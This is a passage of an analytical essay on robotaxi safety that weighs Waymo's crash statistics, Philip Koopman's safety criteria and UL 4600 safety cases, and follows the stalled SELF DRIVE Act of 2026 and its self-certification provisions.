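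Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would cause 22 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with 14 would just pass the statistical test, so 2 billion miles is enough to detect an improvement of about a third. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Injury rates can be measured reliably much sooner than death rates because injuries are so much more common. Human drivers have over 300 injury crashes for every death, based on Waymo's benchmark and the national death rate. Even for serious injuries, luck can't plausibly explain why Waymo had 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This doesn't establish that deaths will fall too. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers skip their seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier. The effect would have to be enormous to cancel a 95% reduction in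 serious crashes, so Piper's bet on the death rate looks good, though the outcome is still uncertain.

### New software, new cities, other drivers

Waymo updates its software frequently, and a good record with last month's version gives little certainty about next month's. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo instead pools the data from every release, because splitting it would weaken the statistics.

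The pooled record does contain some evidence about updates. More than half of Waymo's miles date from the nine months to June 2026, and the injury reduction stayed at around 80%. A bad release would also show up fairly quickly in the injury data. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so it now drives about 4 million a week. At its usual rate, it would have two or three injury crashes over that distance, while a release no better than the average human driver would have about 15. Waymo could therefore start a new count of injury crashes every week or two and still learn something. It could not do the same for deaths, because even a flawless release would need well over a year to collect 272 million miles.

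New cities pose a similar problem. Waymo says its results held up when it added Atlanta to the analysis, and its cars had 87% fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles there. The analysis covers five areas and does not yet include Dallas or any freeway driving.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. A study of insurance claims that Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo's advantage might be smaller against sober professional drivers. One report found that robotaxis would do worse than New York's existing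 for-hire fleet, a finding that Miller (2026) flatly rejects. Waymo says there is no public data on taxis and ride-hailing that would allow a proper comparison.

### What an average hides

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. But if a robotaxi passes one without hitting anybody, that mile still counts as crash-free. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed software update was responsible. Waymo did not address that directly but said it tests every major update rigorously.

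*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, cites 74 cases in which San Francisco's fire department reported that robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of these cases, so they too are missing from injury statistics.

The alternative criterion, absence of unreasonable risk, handles such cases better. It requires engineers to assess each identified hazard separately and leave none with a risk judged unacceptable. NHTSA applies the same idea in recalls. By this standard, passing school buses is a defect regardless of the fleet's average safety record.

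But a car can also be dangerous without having a specific defect. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Crashes would probably rise, yet engineers might find no fault to repair and NHTSA would have nothing to recall. The fleet would immediately fail the positive risk balance criterion. Koopman's main point, a fair one, is that a company that satisfied only one of the two criteria could miss a serious problem.

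### Ten thousand children

In his best-known illustration, Koopman imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding robotaxis that have just run a red light. He expects the public to see lawbreaking cars that kill children, not 30,000 lives saved. The robotaxis satisfy positive risk balance because they kill fewer people than human drivers did, so he concludes that safety requires more than positive risk balance.

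He calls the example extreme and says real cases would differ in degree. It also confuses what people would accept with what they ought to accept. In practice, someone would fix the red-light fault within days, so nobody would have to decide whether to ban the cars. If nobody could fix it, a ban would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and a shocking headline is not obviously a sufficient reason for that. The example does show that who bears the risk matters. Fewer than 8,000 pedestrians of all ages die on American roads each year, so these robotaxis would have shifted a lot of danger from drivers to children.

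In Waymo's record so far, pedestrians benefit even more than people in general, which is evidence against a transfer of risk to them. In The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist*, Piper says that anyone worried about children should ask whether a Waymo or the human driver it replaces is more likely to hit one. That is the right question about risk transfer, but Waymo's page breaks down its results by city and type of crash, not by the victim's age.

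Koopman wants companies to meet several constraints at once, with no trading between them:

- harm no worse than from comparable human-driven vehicles
- crash avoidance as good as a competent commercial driver's
- no substantial shift of risk onto any group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to traffic law, except where a reasonable driver would deviate
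- no behavior that could cost a human driver their license
- conformity with industry safety standards
- no increase in harm across the whole transport system

Koopman borrows the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the term "satisficing" for setting a threshold for each requirement and stopping once the design meets them all. A car that meets every threshold does not have to be perfect before it is released. The seventh constraint, which Koopman admits is controversial, would benefit UL 4600, his own standard. The eighth would make a company responsible for things it barely controls, such as whether people stop taking the bus.

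Waymo argues that its cars would have to raise total driving by over 80% before crashes increased. That figure is too low when its cars replace other cars, because a car with a fifth of the crashes per mile could drive five times as far as the cars it replaced without increasing crashes. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride adds risk from the first mile, so for those trips the figure is too high.

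The list does not include blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Koopman would ask whether the Waymo could reasonably have avoided each crash. That question is more useful to an engineer than who was at fault, and it is a fair one to ask of a company that advertises a superior driver.

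The more serious reply is that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND modeling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. In the school-bus recall, a strict reading of Koopman's fourth constraint would have grounded the fleet until Waymo had a fix. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 11 more injury crashes a week. Keeping the cars away from school buses for a while would have done much less harm, but a list of pass-or-fail constraints doesn't help in choosing between the two options.

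### Waymo's own safety case

Koopman does not think cars should wait for 2 billion miles. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that rare events make it impossible to prove positive risk balance before launch. If ten kinds of dangerous situation each arise once in 100 million miles, a company that collects 100 million miles of data should expect to miss three or four of them, and one of those will turn up about every 27 million miles.

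"Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment," a 2020 paper by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, would let a company launch on a reasonable expectation of safety if it has tested as much as is practicable, engineered the car rigorously, built a strong safety culture and committed itself to learning from operations. To meet the last condition, the company must track near misses and other warning signs, tie each to a claim in the safety case, and act on them before anyone dies. The paper also notes that the RAND model, which supported deploying cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers, assumed the car's safety was known perfectly at launch. A company that deploys early may be wrong that its car is slightly safer.

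Waymo says that its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that argument in its safety case, whose top-level goal is absence of unreasonable risk, and uses the crash data afterwards as a check. Its publicity emphasizes average crash rates, but its engineers evidently don't rely on them alone.

UL 4600 lets each safety case define "safe", so a company could choose either criterion. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, but it sets no limit for the total. Koopman, who helped write the standard, describes this freedom with Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

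In June 2025 Waymo published its own twelve criteria for releasing safety-relevant software, entering new areas or introducing a new vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, they cover whether the car meets its requirements, performs well in its intended place and use, and keeps known risks down, and whether the company can spot new risks after launch. They combine measurements with judgment instead of relying on a single number. This approach is much closer to Koopman's list than to a simple average. Everyone who applies the criteria, up to a steering committee and a safety board, works within Waymo's governance structure.

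In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors read the policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed employees to see whether they followed those policies. Waymo says the program satisfied an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments. A separate audit of remote assistance included a site visit of several days.

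Waymo did more than UL 4600 requires by having an outside firm review its program. But Haddon-Cave's complaint about audits that neglect substance also applies to this one, which came a month before the school-bus recall. Waymo does not report that TÜV SÜD judged whether its risk limits were strict enough, whether the evidence met them, or whether the program conformed to UL 4600.

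## The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026: safety cases that companies certify themselves

Waymo voluntarily wrote a safety case and brought in outside auditors. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in the House of Representatives in February 2026. The bill would require every developer to have a safety case before putting a self-driving vehicle on the market, but it would not require anyone outside the company to read it.

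### What the bill asks for

The original text of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* describes a safety case much as UL 4600 does, as claims supported by arguments and evidence. The safety case must support the manufacturer's conclusion that its driving system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The bill's criterion is therefore the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company chooses the thresholds for meeting it.

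The company must describe its hardware, software, sensors and backups, its operational design domain, its hazard analyses, and how the system responds to potential crashes. It must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including obeying traffic law, responding to school buses and emergency crews, and stopping safely when the car can't continue.

Bilirakis (2026), the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee that handled the bill, offered a rewritten version in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*. It requires the system to meet "the need for motor vehicle safety", which changes little because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. The list of what a safety case "may" cover matters more. It includes how the company manages safety, checks software updates, monitors its cars in use and learns from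 near misses. Making these optional is odd, because Uber's failures in Tempe were largely failures of safety management, and only monitoring will reveal cars that pass school buses without hitting anyone.

Neither version of the bill names UL 4600. The only outside engineering standard they adopt is SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. A company could still organize its safety case around UL 4600, and NHTSA could borrow from it when writing rules on what a safety case must contain. The bill is weaker than UL 4600 in one respect, because it doesn't require an independent assessor. UL 4600 does, though the assessor may work for the company.

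NHTSA could request a safety case under its existing power to demand records. By September 30, 2027, it would also have to issue a formal safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of a driving system. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain why to Congress.

A company that broke these provisions could face civil penalties, but the bill contains no procedure for rejecting a poor safety case. NHTSA would have to request the document, find it inadequate and then show that the company had broken the law. The law firm Sidley expects this to be difficult. Its analysis of the January draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that federal vehicle standards must be objective, whereas the competencies depend on words like "appropriately", "likely" and "sufficient". The bill lets NHTSA set objective requirements for the contents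 of a safety case, which seems to mean the topics it covers rather than how well the car must drive.

The Cruise crash shows how such wording could allow a safety case to omit a real danger. One competency requires a car to respond appropriately to any pedestrian "likely to be present" nearby. Cruise's employees thought a woman trapped under their car was an insane hypothetical, so they could have left that scenario out of a safety case in good faith. NHTSA would then have been arguing about the meaning of "likely" after the woman was hurt.

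### A one-vote margin, then nothing

On February 10, 2026, the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (2026) met and voted 12–11 to advance the bill. Bill Sponsor lists the result as the subcommittee forwarding the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Smart Cities Dive (2026) and Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, incorrectly attributed the vote to the full committee.

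Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had released the draft with Latta in January, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she said she still expected a bipartisan law. Three months later, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026), still presented her as one of the bill's champions.

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee left H.R. 7390 out of the 16 bills it approved on May 21 (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). Committee leaders hoped to attach the bill to a five-year highway package, the BUILD America 250 Act, but the package has stalled too. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote in November that the full House had never debated the package and was unlikely to before the new Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes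 in January 2027, so the sponsors of H.R. 7390 would almost certainly have to reintroduce it under a new number. They would also need to change its dates, since it required NHTSA to issue a rule on crash data by September 30, 2026.

A safety case requirement for trucks has better prospects. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the highway package's section on driverless trucks. Despite the title, only a committee had approved it, by 62 votes to 2. The section would require manufacturers to show in a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one, which is close to positive risk balance. H.R. 7390 also covers trucks, so if Congress had passed both, a truck developer would have had to satisfy both criteria, as Koopman recommends. Democrats will control the House from January, and Rick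 Larsen, who will probably chair its transportation committee, has said he won't start the highway bill from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### The case for one national rule

Supporters mainly object to state laws. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz argued in the committee's *Chairman Cruz* that inconsistent state laws and the lack of federal standards have slowed adoption. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale or introduction of a self-driving vehicle if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. States would keep their traffic, insurance and registration laws, and people could still sue under common law.

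Testifying to the Senate for the industry's association, Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, warned that the lack of a federal law would help China dominate the market. He also called the United States the current world leader and said that deployments had steadily increased. That growth took place under the state rules he wants Congress to replace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports the bill, contradicts him on who leads, arguing that Chinese firms are already ahead in driverless miles and fleet size.

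Farrah's argument about saving lives is stronger, though some of the numbers are shaky. He cited a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which estimated that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with autonomous vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths over three years, and replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only about three times as many deaths, so the estimate seems to depend on the most dangerous drivers being replaced first, and nothing in the bill would make that happen. Waymo's record is better evidence that faster deployment could prevent injuries, but the bill would apply to every developer, including those with no such record.

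The bill would help with that problem by requiring developers to report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for Tesla or Zoox, as the insurers' institute did for Waymo. But reports on individual crashes would be slower, because the bill would allow companies at least 30 days to file them, while Cruise had one day to file its first report.

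### Shown only on request

Michael Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, told the subcommittee in January that a safety case under the draft bill was a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The last claim is slightly unfair, because NHTSA could demand every safety case on the day a fleet launches. But nothing would require it to, and the public would have no right to see the safety cases.

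Brooks also objected that the draft would override state laws on traffic, insurance and registration. The later versions explicitly protect those laws, so much of that complaint no longer applies, but his objection to the safety case provision still does. He also rejected voluntary standards as a substitute, calling reliance on them "a fool's errand" because any company can ignore them.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, made the same point about disclosure in March. Overdrive's *OOIDA warns against driverless-truck-tech 'self-certification,' part of new bill* (2026) reports that the association's president compared the bill to the rules for electronic logging devices, which record truckers' driving hours. Manufacturers certified those devices themselves, some turned out to be open to tampering, and the federal trucking regulator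 is now removing devices from its register. The example shows that a regulator can spend years removing products it never checked. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a trucker may want a logging device that hides illegal hours, whereas no robotaxi company wants a car that crashes. The association also has its own reasons to oppose driverless trucks, since its members would have to compete with them.

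In *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (Reason, 2026), Andrew Miller argues that the bill's language is too subjective to bind anyone and that self-certification benefits the largest companies most. But he wrongly says that companies submit the safety case and can operate unless NHTSA objects. The bill doesn't require them to submit anything until NHTSA asks.

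Miller still prefers the SELF DRIVE Act to its rival, the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would forbid companies to run their systems outside a defined operational design domain. He reasons that regulators can improve a weak national standard more easily than Congress can untangle 34 state regimes. But he underrates the risk in the interim, because states would lose their power to keep out a vehicle as soon as its maker had a safety case, while NHTSA's own standard might arrive in late 2027 or much later. Miller rightly faults safety groups for ignoring the evidence on Waymo, but Congress can't use that evidence to judge whether Waymo's competitors deserve the same trust.

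### Koopman's warning to Congress

In July 2023, Philip Koopman told a House subcommittee that companies had "significant incentives" to cut corners on safety, to the detriment of other road users (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). He said that existing rules put no meaningful limits on developing the technology, and that permissive regulation might serve the industry's short-term desires but not the public. He thought the technology would easily take five years to mature, and perhaps 25.

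About ten weeks later, Cruise decided to keep its fleet running after the San Francisco crash, which fits his warning about incentives well. His timetable looks too pessimistic for Waymo on city streets, but more reasonable for driving in general. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service because the cars had driven through construction zones at speed.

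The testimony predates H.R. 7390, so neither side can cite it as an assessment of the bill. But the bill omits one of the constraints he has proposed, conformity with industry safety standards.

### What other regulators check

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving that takes effect in January 2027. It requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use. In countries that approve vehicle types before sale, a government authority or a technical service it appoints examines the evidence first. The regulation therefore requires what Bilirakis's text makes optional. China, which also approves models before sale, drew up its own mandatory national standard in 2026.

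NHTSA instead plans to identify behavioral competencies and assess them with objective, repeatable tests, according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website. The plan does not mention safety cases, and manufacturers would presumably still certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's chief, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, Claims Journal reported. NHTSA will start by asking for public comment, and Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

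Such tests would remove the arguments over "appropriately" and "likely", but only for situations someone has thought to test. A test for school buses is easy to imagine, but in 2022 NHTSA would have been much less likely to write one for a pedestrian whom another car throws into a robotaxi's path. A safety case should prompt engineers to look for such hazards, so the two methods work better together.

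California requires a permit before a company can run cars with nobody at the wheel, and its Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the application. The SELF DRIVE Act might end that requirement. Bilirakis's text protects state authority over vehicle operation where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system, but a driverless permit is mostly about performance. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke the license of a vehicle already in use, and expects the question to be decided case by case.

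### Is a self-certified safety case worthless?

Self-certification works tolerably for brakes because NHTSA can buy a car, run the same test as the manufacturer and prove the manufacturer wrong. It is a much weaker check on a safety case, which nobody can verify that way. An outsider has to read the argument, understand the evidence and look for what is missing, which takes expertise and access.

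Even for equipment, regulators can end up checking after the vehicles are on the road. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis, which were already operating in Austin. Unlike Amazon's Zoox, Tesla had not gone through the federal process for exempting unconventional vehicles.

A safety case that a company certifies itself can still be useful, because writing it can lead engineers to change the car even if no regulator ever reads it. Regulators and lawyers could also ask for the document after a crash. Under the bill, NHTSA could have demanded to see whether Cruise had identified the dragging hazard, and an injured person's lawyer could have sought the same information in court. That gives an honest company a reason to take the work seriously, though it might also tempt a company worried about that scrutiny to have its lawyers write something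 vague.

### Would prior review only cause delay?

The record of prior review gives this claim some support. California's permit process did not catch the fault that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian, and Waymo's outside audit did not prevent the school-bus recall.

Delay can also lead to injuries, depending on how safe the new fleet is. Suppose a six-month review holds up a fleet that would drive a million miles a week, replacing human driving mile for mile. Human drivers would have about 98 injury crashes over those 26 million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 18. The delay would therefore lead to about 80 more injury crashes. If the new fleet were instead twice as dangerous as human drivers, the delay would prevent about 98. Supporters of fast deployment tend to assume that a new fleet will be as safe as Waymo's, but nobody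 knows whether it is until it has driven a lot of miles or someone competent has examined the developer's evidence.

Reviewing every software version in advance would be a bad idea, since a company may release many a year and the reviews would delay those that fix dangerous faults. A review before the first driverless service, and again before a major expansion, would cause far less delay. Waymo runs large driverless services in San Francisco and Los Angeles under a permit system, which suggests that such a system doesn't have to prevent deployment, although it doesn't show how much sooner the cars might have arrived without one.

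California's permits were also useful after the review had failed. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, before Cruise had recalled any cars for the fault. It could act that quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company would have no federal permit to suspend, so NHTSA would have to rely on penalties and recalls.

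Congress could also adopt the procedure Miller mistakenly thought was in the bill, under which companies file the safety case at launch and operate unless NHTSA objects. Companies would not have to wait for approval, and the procedure would address the truckers' complaint that the government might never receive the document. It would improve safety only if NHTSA had engineers with time to read the safety cases, and neither version of the bill provides money for those engineers.
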